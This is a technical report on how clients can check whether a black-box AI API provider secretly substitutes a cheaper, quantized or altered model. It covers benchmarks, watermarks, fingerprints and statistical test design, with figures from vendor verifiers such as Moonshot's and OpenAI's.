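# Checking a black-box model from a supplier with benchmarks and watermarks

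## The client, the provider and the supplier

Most organisations that use a large AI model have no copy of it. They send requests through an application programming interface (API) to a company that runs the model, and pay for the answers. Often that company did not build the model. It may resell access to someone else's model or run a copy that the builder has released publicly, and the buyer has only the seller's word for which model produced the answers. Two tools for checking the seller's claim from outside are benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known correct answers, and watermarks, which are signals that someone planted in a model's behaviour or answers to recognise it later.

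In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an unofficial reseller that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-5 at OpenAI's own price. When they sent the service a set of identification prompts, the answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, an open-source model with nine billion parameters that costs little to run. The resemblance is statistical, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as evidence of substitution without claiming to know what ran on the reseller's machines. An ordinary customer, who sent a question and received text labelled GPT-5, would not have had this evidence.

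The names for the parties to such a sale come from *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services* (2019), by the IBM researchers Canim, Kundu and Payne. The client has an input and wants an answer to it. The supplier owns a model and answers requests with it. The provider takes the client's request, claims to pass it to the supplier, and returns an answer. An honest provider, as the paper defines it, only passes on the request and returns the supplier's answer. Canim and colleagues had classification in mind, where the answer is a list of probabilities over possible labels (0.9 for "cheetah", 0.1 for "mouse"). Other services return only the winning label, and a language model returns text.

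It has since become common for the supplier to publish the model and for many companies to host it. On the marketplace OpenRouter, for example, the client names a model and OpenRouter picks a host for each request. By default, it weighs price against speed and reliability, according to its *provider routing* page. The host is then the provider, and the supplier never sees the request, so it can't tell the client whether its model answered.

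The provider knows nearly everything that matters here. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for auditing resellers, lists what a reseller controls: which model gets each request, how the answer is sampled, what hidden instructions are placed before the client's text, and how much the model has been compressed. The supplier knows its own model but not what happened to requests that never reached it. The client knows the model's stated name, the price and the answers. The client may also have a reference channel, which is a way to get answers from the genuine model without going through the provider, such as an account with the supplier or a local copy of a published model. In the basic case, the client trusts the supplier and distrusts only the provider.

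### What a black box hides

A model's architecture is the number and kind of its layers of computation and how they connect. Hyperparameters are numbers that the builder chooses, such as the width of a layer or the speed at which training adjusts the model. The weights, also called parameters, are numbers that training sets. A large language model has billions of weights, which store what it learned.

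Decoding settings are applied after training, when the model generates text. At each step, a language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software running it draws one at random, favouring tokens with higher scores. The best-known setting, temperature, divides all the scores by a number T before the software turns them into probabilities. Suppose that at T = 1 one token has an 80% chance and the only other token has 20%. At T = 0.5 the chances become 94% and 6%, and at T = 2 they become 67% and 33%. The same weights can therefore produce more predictable or more erratic text depending on T. Other settings cut off unlikely tokens or penalise repetition.

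Canim and colleagues call a model a black box when its architecture and hyperparameters are unknown. In *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, Boenisch (2020) instead defines a black-box setting as one where a person can only send queries through an interface, while white-box access includes all the parameters. A client would need white-box access to the provider's machine to compare the weights there with the supplier's, or to rerun a request and check whether the result matched.

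Publishing the weights does not solve this problem. A client who downloads the genuine model knows what should be running but still cannot inspect the provider's machine. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses this situation, in which the client has an authentic local copy but usually receives only text from the provider. Even the settings that a client requests may have no effect. By default, OpenRouter can send a request to a host that does not support one of its parameters, and the host ignores that parameter.

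### What the provider may serve instead

A provider usually substitutes another model to save money. Canim and colleagues imagined a seller who advertises a deep neural network with hundreds of layers but runs a support vector machine, an older and much lighter kind of classifier. A language-model provider can similarly substitute a smaller model from the same family. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B, with 70 billion parameters, in place of Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion. The provider can also use a model from another family, as the reseller of "GPT-5" seems to have done, or an older release. Substituting an older release of the same size is subtle, since successive models in a family tend to resemble each other.

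Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, is subtler still. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed for 70 billion weights, from 140 gigabytes to 70. The quantized model is derived from the original and behaves nearly the same, with small shifts in the probabilities of its answers. Whether this counts as substitution depends on what the provider told the client. A client who chose an endpoint labelled 8-bit has no complaint about getting 8 bits. OpenRouter lets buyers filter hosts by precision, with options from 4 bits to 32 and "unknown".

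A provider may also serve a fine-tuned variant, which is a copy trained further on other data. This could be harmless or an attempt to change the model's behaviour. Providers may also swap models for reasons other than greed. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider under heavy load might divert requests to a less busy variant, though the client would still not get the model it ordered.

Finally, the provider can mix. It answers a share ρ of requests with the cheap model and the rest with the genuine one, so the client receives answers from a blend:

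blend = (1 − ρ) × genuine + ρ × substitute

A client cannot detect the scheme from any single answer, and the blend gets closer to the genuine model as ρ falls. The provider also saves less as ρ falls, which gives it a reason not to make ρ too small. Fang and colleagues add that the provider can choose which model answers based on the question, the account or the time of day, instead of at random. A client's test questions may then not get the same treatment as its ordinary traffic.

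### Identity, integrity and quality

"This is the supplier's model" can mean that the answers come only from the named model (identity), that nobody has altered that model (integrity), or that the service performs as advertised (quality). An altered model can keep its identity, as a quantized copy does. Quality can hold or fail independently of the other two.

Moonshot AI, the supplier of the openly published Kimi models, encountered this problem when users reported odd benchmark scores from companies hosting its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the cases to misused decoding settings. In those cases, the hosts apparently served the right model but ran it badly. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, observed in August 2025 that even knowing a host's level of quantization may not be enough to predict how its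 copy will perform. Zhang and colleagues found a reseller's service whose answers matched Gemini-2.5-flash in identification tests but which scored about 37% on a set of medical examination questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Conversely, two unrelated models can get about the same score on a test.

(The vocabulary is not settled. Zhang and colleagues say "model provenance integrity" for what is here called identity, and Boenisch uses "integrity" for a low rate of false accusations.)

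A benchmark measures a model's quality on a set of tasks. If the provider's score falls well below the genuine model's, something is wrong, but the client cannot tell from the score alone whether the cause is another model, an altered one or a bad setting. An equal score does not prove that the model is genuine, because another model could do the tasks equally well.

Watermarks are meant to show where a model came from. In the scheme most useful to a client with black-box access, the supplier trains the model to give prearranged, unusual answers to a few secret inputs, called trigger inputs. Someone who knows the secret sends those inputs to the provider and counts how many of the prearranged answers come back. A robust watermark is built to survive changes to the model, so it is evidence of identity but a poor guide to integrity, because an altered copy is supposed to pass. A fragile watermark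 is a set of inputs whose answers change when anyone alters the model even slightly, so it gives evidence of integrity.

There are also output watermarks, which leave a statistical pattern, set by a secret key, in the text a model writes. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) explains that such a mark identifies generated text but does not directly identify the model a service runs. Cai and colleagues note that a supplier could put the same mark on the output of several models. A client who finds the mark learns that the text came from some system holding the key, but this may be only weak evidence that the client got the expensive model.

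A fingerprint is a recognisable trait that nobody planted. The distinction from watermarks follows *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which separates checking a mark with a key from comparing a suspect model's natural behaviour with a reference. Some authors use "fingerprint" for planted marks too. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, calls them "invasive" fingerprints, but this report counts them as watermarks. The supplier has to add a watermark in advance and cannot add one to copies already in other people's hands, whereas a client with a reference channel can take a fingerprint without asking anyone. Fingerprints mainly address identity, but a sensitive enough comparison of answers will also react to alterations, and the client then has to work out whether it has found a different model or an altered one.

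### False alarms and power

All these tests are statistical, because even the genuine model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong, and ask how surprising the data would be if it were true. Here the null hypothesis is that the provider is honest, which Cai and colleagues define as the provider's answers to every prompt following the same probabilities as the named model's. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test flags an honest provider, and power is the probability that it flags one who substitutes another model.

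Take a client with 50 obscure factual questions and a record of the genuine model's answer to each. Asked again, the genuine model departs from its recorded answer 10% of the time, and a cheaper model departs from it 50% of the time. (These rates are invented, but they lie within the ranges that Fang and colleagues measured for questions of this sort.) The client counts mismatches and flags the provider if there are too many. If the questions behave independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance of a flag:

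| Test | Honest provider | 1 request in 8 substituted | 1 in 4 substituted | All substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions, flag at 8 or more mismatches | 12% | 48% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 50 questions, flag at 10 or more | 2.5% | 21% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| 200 questions, flag at 30 or more | 1.6% | 53% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The "honest provider" column shows the false-alarm rate, and the other columns show the test's power. Wholesale substitution is easy to catch. To catch more providers who cheat on one request in eight, the client can lower the threshold from 10 mismatches to 8, but it then falsely accuses about one honest provider in eight. Fang and colleagues treat false alarms as the more serious error because an accusation is costly to an honest business. Asking more questions raises the power and lowers the false-alarm rate, but it costs more.

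That last remedy depends on the 10% being right. Suppose an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the client assumed, so the genuine model departs from its recorded answers 15% of the time. A provider who cheats on one request in eight has the same mismatch rate. Asking more questions then makes the test more likely to flag the honest provider wrongly. The 50-question test with the bar at 10 flags it 21% of the time, and the 200-question test 53%.

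So the null hypothesis has to cover every way an honest provider might run the model, which reduces the test's power. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and set its threshold by the worst of them. Across 26 endpoints that it classed as honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% of them substituted, power ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 across the four main comparisons. It was lowest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model at the same size, so about two in three providers making that swap would have passed.

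## What a trusted supplier must provide

A trusted supplier, an untrusted provider and a black-box model make up one of three scenarios that Canim and colleagues describe in their 2019 paper, which is also listed under the title *Uncheatable Machine Learning Inference*. For this scenario, they propose four methods, and each asks something different of the supplier:

- In a steganographic test, the supplier trains its model to recognise a message hidden in an ordinary-looking input. The client mixes such inputs into its requests to the provider.
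- In a seeded comparison, the supplier publishes the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The client then starts a second copy with the supplier and checks that the answers match exactly.
- In a benchmark comparison, the client sends the same labelled inputs to the supplier and the provider and compares their accuracy. The supplier only has to answer.
- With answer certificates, the supplier attaches a key or an explanation to each answer that a provider could not easily forge.

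The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no false-alarm rate or power for any of these methods.

In another scenario, the client still trusts the supplier, but the model is "whitebox", which Canim and colleagues use to mean that the supplier has published its architecture, hyperparameters and training procedure. The trained weights may be unavailable or too costly to reproduce. A client that can run the trained model uses its own copy as the reference. For clients that can't, the paper proposes a panel of auditors who run the model and record its performance on a ledger open only to approved members. The system pays auditors whose figures agree with the majority, and it works only if the auditors do not collude.

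In the remaining scenario, the client does not trust the supplier and wants to check its claims about accuracy, robustness or speed. Comparing the provider's answers with the supplier's does not help, because the supplier's own answers are in doubt. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents one response, which uses cryptographic proofs to let outsiders confirm a closed model's benchmark results.

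### What trust has to cover

The client has to trust that the supplier's reference channel returns real outputs from the model it ordered. It doesn't have to believe the model is good, since a mediocre model can still be the one it ordered. If the supplier secretly served a compressed copy to its direct customers through this channel, a host running the full model would differ from the reference and might be flagged, while a host running the same compressed copy would pass.

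If a test depends on secrets, the supplier must also protect them. A provider that obtains the trigger inputs and their prearranged answers can store them in a table and run any model it likes for all other inputs. A supplier that colludes with the provider could also defeat the test by handing over the secrets or certifying answers that its model never produced, and no statistical test of the provider's answers would reveal the collusion.

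Suppliers usually have a reason to oppose substitution, since a bad imitation harms their reputation, but their interests can differ from the client's. Moonshot AI, for example, sells access to its Kimi models and also plans a public leaderboard of the other companies that host them. It could gain customers by setting a standard that its competitors fail. Moonshot publishes its test scripts and its own scores, which gives outsiders some way to check the standard.

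The amount of trust required depends on the test. Fang and colleagues' method needs only an official API that serves the named model. The supplier need not know about the audit.

### A reference for a named version

Without a reference channel, a client who gets a strange answer cannot tell whether the genuine model would have given it too. For a closed model, the natural channel is the supplier's official API. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's API this way for nine closed models. Its test examines tool calls, in which a model uses the surrounding software to do something such as create a calendar entry. The test offers the model several equivalent tools and records which one it calls. It accepted all nine comparisons of a model with itself and rejected all 36 pairs of different models.

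A reference can also be a stored record. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* sends a host Moonshot's test prompts and compares the host's tool calls with official answers supplied with the test. Either way, the client needs to know how much the reference varies. According to Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, repeated runs of the official API averaged 76% on a measure of whether the model calls tools when it should, and the lowest score was 75.81%. Moonshot accepts hosts that score above 73%. A score of 70% is therefore unlikely to be ordinary variation in the official service, but the extra allowance down to 73% is Moonshot's judgement.

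The reference must be a fixed version with an exact name. "Kimi K2" is not exact enough, because the model's chat template, the file that turns a conversation into the single string of text the model reads, has changed. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guide from the vLLM project, which makes software for running language models, recommends copies of Kimi K2 whose templates changed after a particular revision. A host who downloaded the model earlier could have the right weights and still handle tool calls badly. Unless the supplier has said which template belongs to the version on sale, the client cannot tell whether such a host has broken its promise.

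Exact names also matter because successive releases can be hard to tell apart. *API-TAIL* tested an older model, Qwen3.6-27B, as a hidden substitute for Qwen3.8-27B. When the older model came from a third-party host and answered 10% of requests, an audit of 200 long answers caught the substitution 69% of the time. When it came from its developer's own platform, the audit caught it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. How the older model was run evidently had a large effect on detection. If the supplier uses one name for both releases, the client also can't argue that the substitution breached the contract.

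When a supplier updates its model, a reseller who forwards requests gets the new version immediately, while a host with a downloaded copy keeps the old one. A client who checks against stored answers may then accuse the honest reseller, and one who checks against fresh answers from the supplier may accuse the host. The risk is greatest with strict tests. The test for image classifiers in *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) declares a model altered if a single answer differs from the record, so an honest update could trigger it at once.

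Suppliers can avoid this by announcing the date of each change and keeping the old version available while clients make new records. Moonshot gives hosts early access to models so that they can check their systems before users arrive. Clients who run audits would need similar notice.

### Tests that the provider cannot recognise

Moonshot's prompts and official answers are public, which is acceptable for finding hosts who make mistakes, but a dishonest host can learn the prompts and reserve the genuine model for them. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar trick against secret trigger inputs. A provider normally answers with a cheap model, but when it suspects that a request is a test, it uses an account with the supplier to forward the request to the genuine model. The provider can then return the correct mark without having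 to understand it or know any key.

The provider sees each test when the client sends it, so the client needs new tests even if the old ones were kept secret beforehand. Fang and colleagues generate factual questions through the official API and keep those that the genuine model answers consistently. They can also select questions that a cheaper model answers differently. A client can replace these questions without asking the supplier for anything.

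*PublicCheck* measures what happens when tests leak. Its test images lie near the boundary between two of the classifier's labels, where a small change to the model is likely to flip the answer. An earlier method, Sensitive Samples, made test images by adjusting individual pixels. In the *PublicCheck* experiments, a dishonest provider retrained a compressed model on between 10 and 2,000 leaked tests per label. With 1,000 leaked Sensitive Samples per label, the model passed more than 80% of new ones. With leaked *PublicCheck* images, it passed fewer than 2%, however many had leaked.

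The tests also have to look like ordinary requests. A detector in the same experiments picked out 91.2% of the pixel-adjusted images but less than 2.3% of *PublicCheck*'s. If it had been loosened enough to catch 90% of *PublicCheck*'s images, it would also have wrongly flagged about half of ordinary images. Single-use tests are practical in this setting because about five images are enough for a check, and each takes roughly two to nine seconds to make on a laptop with a graphics processor.

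Triggers are harder to hide in text. Zhao and colleagues found that the simplest version of theirs, a coded tag appended to a prompt, looked like a string of random words. They hid the tag in fluent machine-written text instead, but conceded that existing detectors of such text could easily spot it. Their remaining defence is that a provider who filters out everything that looks machine-written will also turn away ordinary customers.

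### What the provider may change

Without a list of permitted settings, an auditor has to guess which ones an honest provider might use. In *API-TAIL*, a reasonable guess that left out repetition penalties led the test to flag the endpoint run by Qwen3.8-27B's own developer in 26.9% of short-answer audits. Adding five penalty settings lowered the highest false-alarm rate for any ordinary endpoint in that comparison to 3.5%. The team had learned from an earlier study that the developer applies a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that have already appeared, which the developer could have published itself.

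The list also has to specify whether compression is allowed, because a test may not give the client a clear answer about compressed copies. *API-TAIL* passed hosts running 4-bit copies when the answers were short. On long answers from Gemma-4-31B-it, it flagged the 4-bit hosts in 2% to 53% of audits, though most of them also ignored the requested temperature. A host whose only known peculiarity was its 4-bit weights was flagged in 13.5% of audits.

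The more settings a supplier permits, the less power the client's test has, because the threshold has to suit all of them. *API-TAIL* normally estimates the provider's temperature from the answers before looking for unusual ones. Without that step, a single threshold had to cover every permitted temperature, and the power to detect 10% substitution fell to zero in three of the four main comparisons.

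Moonshot, by contrast, enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, in its own API for its reasoning mode. When it verifies other hosts, it first checks that they enforce the required parameters, then runs the benchmarks only on those that pass. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* points clients who want to run other benchmarks to a recommended configuration.

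Canim and colleagues exclude providers who alter the client's input or the supplier's output, because they think such changes would probably need case-by-case solutions. These changes are routine with language models. Many providers add their own instructions, called a system prompt, which change the answers but not the weights. One host openly documents this practice, and *API-TAIL* flagged that host in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones.

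Wang, Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in two other tests of text. When they added system prompts to genuine models, Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of answers from two services, made a false accusation in 67% of cases. The rank-based uniformity test of Zhu and colleagues did so in 53%. Their own test of tool choices did so in 7%, apparently because a system prompt changes a model's wording more readily than its choice among equivalent tools. (Some services also discard the text around a tool call, which leaves a test of text with little to examine.)

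A supplier could forbid such changes in its terms or require providers to disclose them. If a provider discloses its system prompt, the client can add the same prompt on the reference channel before comparing answers. Edited answers are harder to check, because changing one word can make an exact comparison fail or invalidate a signature on the original text. The provider could offer an unedited mode for audits, but the client would then have to assume that ordinary requests reach the same model.

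### Other ways to divide the roles

*PublicCheck* describes four commercial parties, one more than Canim and colleagues. A developer builds the model, an agent brokers its use without seeing inside it, a service provider runs it, and clients send requests. The developer sends a copy of the model and a sample of encrypted training data to an independent verification server. The server makes the tests, records the genuine model's answers, and gives each paying user a few of the tests.

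This relieves the developer of running audits, but the client must trust the server to keep true records and protect the tests. The developer also has to give an outsider a complete copy of its model, which a company selling a closed model may refuse to do. *PublicCheck* also assumes that the dishonest provider can inspect the weights because it hosts them, whereas a reseller who only forwards requests cannot inspect them.

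The roles in Zhao and colleagues' paper are closer to those of 2019: a team that develops a model, a company that buys access to it, and the company's users. The paper adds a second kind of fraud to substitution, in which the company serves a cheap model B and calls it A. In the second kind, the company serves the developer's model A but presents it as its own invention, B. The user may then be getting a good model, and the main victim is the developer.

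A's watermark can expose both frauds. If the company claims to serve A, a missing mark counts against it, so to pass B off as A it must forge the mark or forward the client's tests to the real A. If it claims to serve B, finding A's mark counts against it, so to pass A off as B it must block or erase the mark. A watermark designed to protect ownership may therefore survive every attempt at erasure and still be useless to a client whose provider forwards the tests.

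Zhao and colleagues also have the developer or a trusted third party keep the software that makes triggers and checks the replies, so a client cannot run the test alone.

### What each test needs

The table counts a supplier as helping with a request only if it does more than answer an ordinary query. "Weights" means that the client has the model's weights. A client who has the weights also has the architecture, so the last column shows which tests a client can still run without knowing anything about the architecture.

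| Test | Labelled questions | Reference answers | Planted mark | Supplier's help on each request | Weights | Works without knowing the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark comparison | Yes | Yes, or a published score | No | No | No | Yes |
| Factual questions of Fang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model Equality Testing | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rank-based uniformity test | No | Yes | No | No | Yes, unless the reference API gives token probabilities | Only with those probabilities |
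| *API-TAIL* | No | Yes, from a local copy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tool choices, as in *AgentProv* | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Seeded comparison | No | Yes, with the same seed | No | No | No | Yes |
| *PublicCheck* | No | Yes, from the verification server | No | No | No, but the server has a copy | Yes |
| Steganographic test | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Trigger inputs trained into the model | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
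| Trigger check of Zhao and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in the supplier's API | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output watermark | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the supplier adds it as it generates text | No | Yes |
| Answer certificate | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benchmark proof of South and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes, a proof covering the benchmark answers | No | Yes |

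## Comparing benchmark scores

Canim and colleagues call their benchmark comparison "probabilistic benchmarking". It has four steps:

1. The client collects k inputs for which it already knows the right answers.
2. It sends each input once to the provider and once to the supplier.
3. It marks both sets of answers and works out each side's accuracy, the share of answers that are right.
4. If the provider's accuracy is lower, the client concludes that the provider is probably cheating. If the two are roughly equal, it concludes that the provider is probably honest.

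Canim and colleagues note that chance variation in the scores depends on k, but they don't say how large k should be or how far apart the scores must be. Standard statistical methods can provide both numbers. The conclusions in step 4 are harder to fix, because a score alone does not identify a model.

### How many questions it takes

Let s be the supplier's accuracy and p the provider's, each measured on n questions. The usual test for two proportions divides the gap between them by the gap that chance alone typically produces:

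z = (s − p) / √(2a(1 − a)/n)

Here a is the average of s and p. The client flags the provider if z is above 1.645, which happens to an honest provider 5% of the time. This is a one-sided test, so a provider that outscores the supplier always passes. If the supplier gets 958 of 1,140 questions right and the provider gets 912, their scores are 84% and 80% and z is about 2.5, so the client flags the provider.

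The client can also estimate beforehand how many questions it needs. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the number per side is roughly

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [s(1 − s) + p(1 − p)] / (s − p)²

where s and p now stand for the true accuracies. The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.842 sets the power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions.

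This makes partial substitution expensive to catch. If the provider uses the cheap model for a share ρ of requests, the gap shrinks to ρ times its full size, and the number of questions grows by about 1/ρ². The table shows the questions needed per side when the genuine model scores 84%:

| Substitute's accuracy | All requests substituted | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 11 | 42 | 150 | 550 |
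| 80% | 1,140 | 4,360 | 17,000 | 67,300 |
| 83% | 17,000 | 67,300 | 268,000 | 1.07 million |

The top row uses the scores from the medical questions mentioned earlier, which are far enough apart that a few questions reveal the gap. The figure of 11 is rough because the formula relies on an approximation that works badly for so few answers, so a careful client would ask a few dozen. In the bottom row, a client would have to send a million questions to each side to catch a provider who substitutes a nearly equal model in one request in eight.

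### Pairing the answers

The formula above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both sides answered the same questions and a hard question is usually hard for both. McNemar's test uses this. It ignores every question that both sides got right or both got wrong. Of the rest, let b be the number that only the supplier got right and c the number that only the provider got right:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

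If the provider is honest, a disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so b and c differ only by chance.

Suppose the client sends the same 380 questions to the supplier and the provider. The supplier gets 319 right and the provider 303, again about 84% and 80%. On 38 questions only one of them is right, the supplier on 27 and the provider on 11. McNemar's z is 2.6, so the client flags the provider. The unpaired test gives a z of 1.5 on the same answers, which is too low to flag the provider.

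The number of questions needed is now about

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the gap in accuracy and d is the share of questions that only one side gets right. With a gap of 4 points and a d of 10%, the client needs about 380 questions instead of 1,140. The saving depends on d. If the two sides' answers really were unrelated, d would be about 30% and the formula would give 1,140 again. A model that often changes its answer when asked twice therefore gains little from pairing. The client can find out in advance by sending the same questions to the supplier twice.

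Some benchmarks have few questions, each asked many times. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest often used as a benchmark, has only 30 problems a year, so 32 attempts at each make 960 answers. The repetition reduces chance variation, since an honest provider has the same chance as the supplier of solving each problem. But 30 problems cover a narrow range of what a model does, and a provider could easily notice the same problem arriving 32 times.

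### Compressed models and hidden temperatures

Cai and colleagues tried benchmarks on one of the likeliest substitutions, a quantized copy. They ran five open models at full precision and again in FP8, a format that uses 8 bits per weight. The tests were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Each cell gives the full-precision score followed by the FP8 score, in per cent:

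| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.76 / 62.30 | 65.43 / 61.64 | 20.43 / 15.24 | 22.60 / 20.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.17 / 77.84 | 88.36 / 87.49 | 35.57 / 35.61 | 29.55 / 33.21 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 71.86 / 71.89 | 81.84 / 79.51 | 33.34 / 32.56 | 28.79 / 27.78 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.17 / 81.99 | 86.83 / 86.85 | 37.40 / 37.66 | 30.05 / 31.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.12 / 58.70 | 35.96 / 32.30 | 9.01 / 7.62 | 21.59 / 22.73 |

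Most of the gaps are small, and in several cases the compressed model scored higher than the original. The compressed Llama-3-70B beat the original by nearly 4 points on GPQA Diamond, so a one-sided test for a lower score would never have flagged it there. The largest drop is 5 points, for Llama-3-8B on MATH, but it deserves little weight. Cai and colleagues ran that test four times at a temperature of 0.5 and report a spread of exactly zero for the compressed copy, though four independent runs are unlikely to have produced identical scores.

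The MMLU figures are steadier, and Cai and colleagues obtained them by computing the probability of each answer letter and simulating 100 runs from those probabilities. Compression lowered Llama-3-70B's score by 0.33 points, while the scores of either version varied by about 0.15 points from run to run. A client could in principle detect the difference with 80% power by putting all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions to each model three times, or over 40,000 questions per model. This estimate leaves out software differences between honest hosts. Cai and colleagues point out that auditors usually run out of budget or hit rate limits long before sending that many questions.

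In the same study, scores on most benchmarks barely varied between runs at temperatures up to 1, so a single run was fairly reliable. Cai and colleagues conclude that an auditor could easily notice a service falling short of a published score. But if the provider does not disclose its temperature, the auditor cannot tell whether a weaker model or a higher temperature caused the drop, even when the drop is large.

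A threshold low enough for every permitted temperature would protect honest providers, at the cost in power described earlier.

### When no gap appears

Similar scores may also mean only that the client asked too few questions to detect a difference. Suppose the client asks each side 200 questions, and the supplier scores 84% to the provider's 82%. The unpaired z is only about 0.5, so the client does not flag the provider. But at the usual 95% level, the same data are compatible with a true gap of up to 8 points. The client has learned very little, and a provider would be wrong to advertise the result as proof that its model has no problems.

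To conclude that the provider is good enough, the client has to reverse the burden of proof. It chooses a tolerated margin M, the largest drop in accuracy it is willing to accept, and clears the provider only if

(s − p) + 1.645 × √([s(1 − s) + p(1 − p)]/n) < M

A provider that is truly M points worse then passes only 5% of the time. In the example above, the left side is about 8 points, so the client could not clear the provider for any smaller margin. If the margin is 3 points and both services truly score 84%, the client needs about 1,850 questions per side for an 80% chance of clearing the provider. Pairing cuts this to about 690 if exactly one service is right on 10% of the questions. An honest provider can fail this test when the client has too little data, so a failure is a reason to collect more data and does not show cheating.

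The margin M should be larger than the score differences that the genuine model shows under permitted settings, or honest providers will keep failing. It should also be smaller than both the drop that would harm the client's work and the gap between the genuine model and any substitute the client is worried about. Sometimes no margin meets all these conditions. For example, to rule out the FP8 copy of Llama-3-70B with MMLU, the client would need a margin below a third of a point, and ordinary differences between honest hosts could easily exceed that.

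Moonshot's own service averages 76% on tool calls, and Moonshot sets the pass mark for hosts at 73%, which allows a margin of 3 points. It compares a host's measured score directly with the pass mark, without allowing for random variation. A host whose true score is exactly 73% would therefore pass about half the time.

### Checks that suppliers publish for their hosts

Moonshot AI built the K2 Vendor Verifier test because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and, according to the company, customers had no easy way to check. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the test has no independent answer key. The official answers in EvalScope's version record what Moonshot's own service did with the same conversations.

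The main score is an F1 score, which measures how well two sets of decisions agree:

F1 = 2B / (2B + H + O)

B is the number of conversations in which both the host and the official record have a tool call, H the number in which only the host does, and O the number in which only the official record does. If B is 400 and H and O are each 100, F1 is 80%. Moonshot's own service scores well below 100% because it does not always repeat its recorded decisions. The verifier also counts the tool calls whose arguments are in the format the tool requires.

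An honest supplier can fail the check. The vLLM guide describes how an engineer tried to reproduce the near-perfect tool calling of Moonshot's service on his own installation and ended up debugging how vLLM and the model's chat template worked together.

The later Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot released alongside Kimi K2.6, tests more than tool calls. After the settings check described earlier, it runs five benchmarks, each meant to expose a particular kind of fault. OCRBench takes five minutes and checks whether the host can handle images at all. MMMU Pro tests how the host prepares images for the model. AIME 2025 requires very long answers, which reveal quantization damage and memory bugs that don't show up in short ones. The other two are the tool-call test and SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks that Moonshot runs but has not released with the rest.

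Moonshot uses its own API's scores as the reference: 91.0% on OCRBench, 78.8% on MMMU Pro's vision questions, and 98.4% on AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. It also lists the temperature, top-p and maximum answer length behind each score so a host can copy them. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. An infrastructure company can run this before launching a model, but few customers could repeat it every week.

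OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* describes similar checks for companies that host gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly published models, and for developers who want to test a host. It begins with a quick test of tool calls, in which a host should produce no invalid requests and score over 90% on both pass@k and pass^k. By the usual definitions, pass@k is the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of k attempts, and pass^k is the share that succeed in all of them. A large difference between the two would mean that the host works only some of the time. The guide then recommends AIME with 16 attempts per problem and GPQA with 8. OpenAI says that a host with results "similar" to the published ones is probably running the model correctly, but it does not define "similar".

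MiniMax, another Chinese developer, offers a verifier for companies that host its M2 model. EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* adapts it for M2.5 and M2.7 as well. Each prompt can carry a label that selects which checks to run on the reply. One check runs on every reply and catches the most common fault, which is that the host returns the model's reasoning without an answer.

### What comparisons of hosts have found

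Results from August 2025 show that a low score is a poor guide to its cause. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, with 32 runs at each of several hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts scored 93.3% (28 of the 30 problems), Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and a service called CompactifAI 36.7%.

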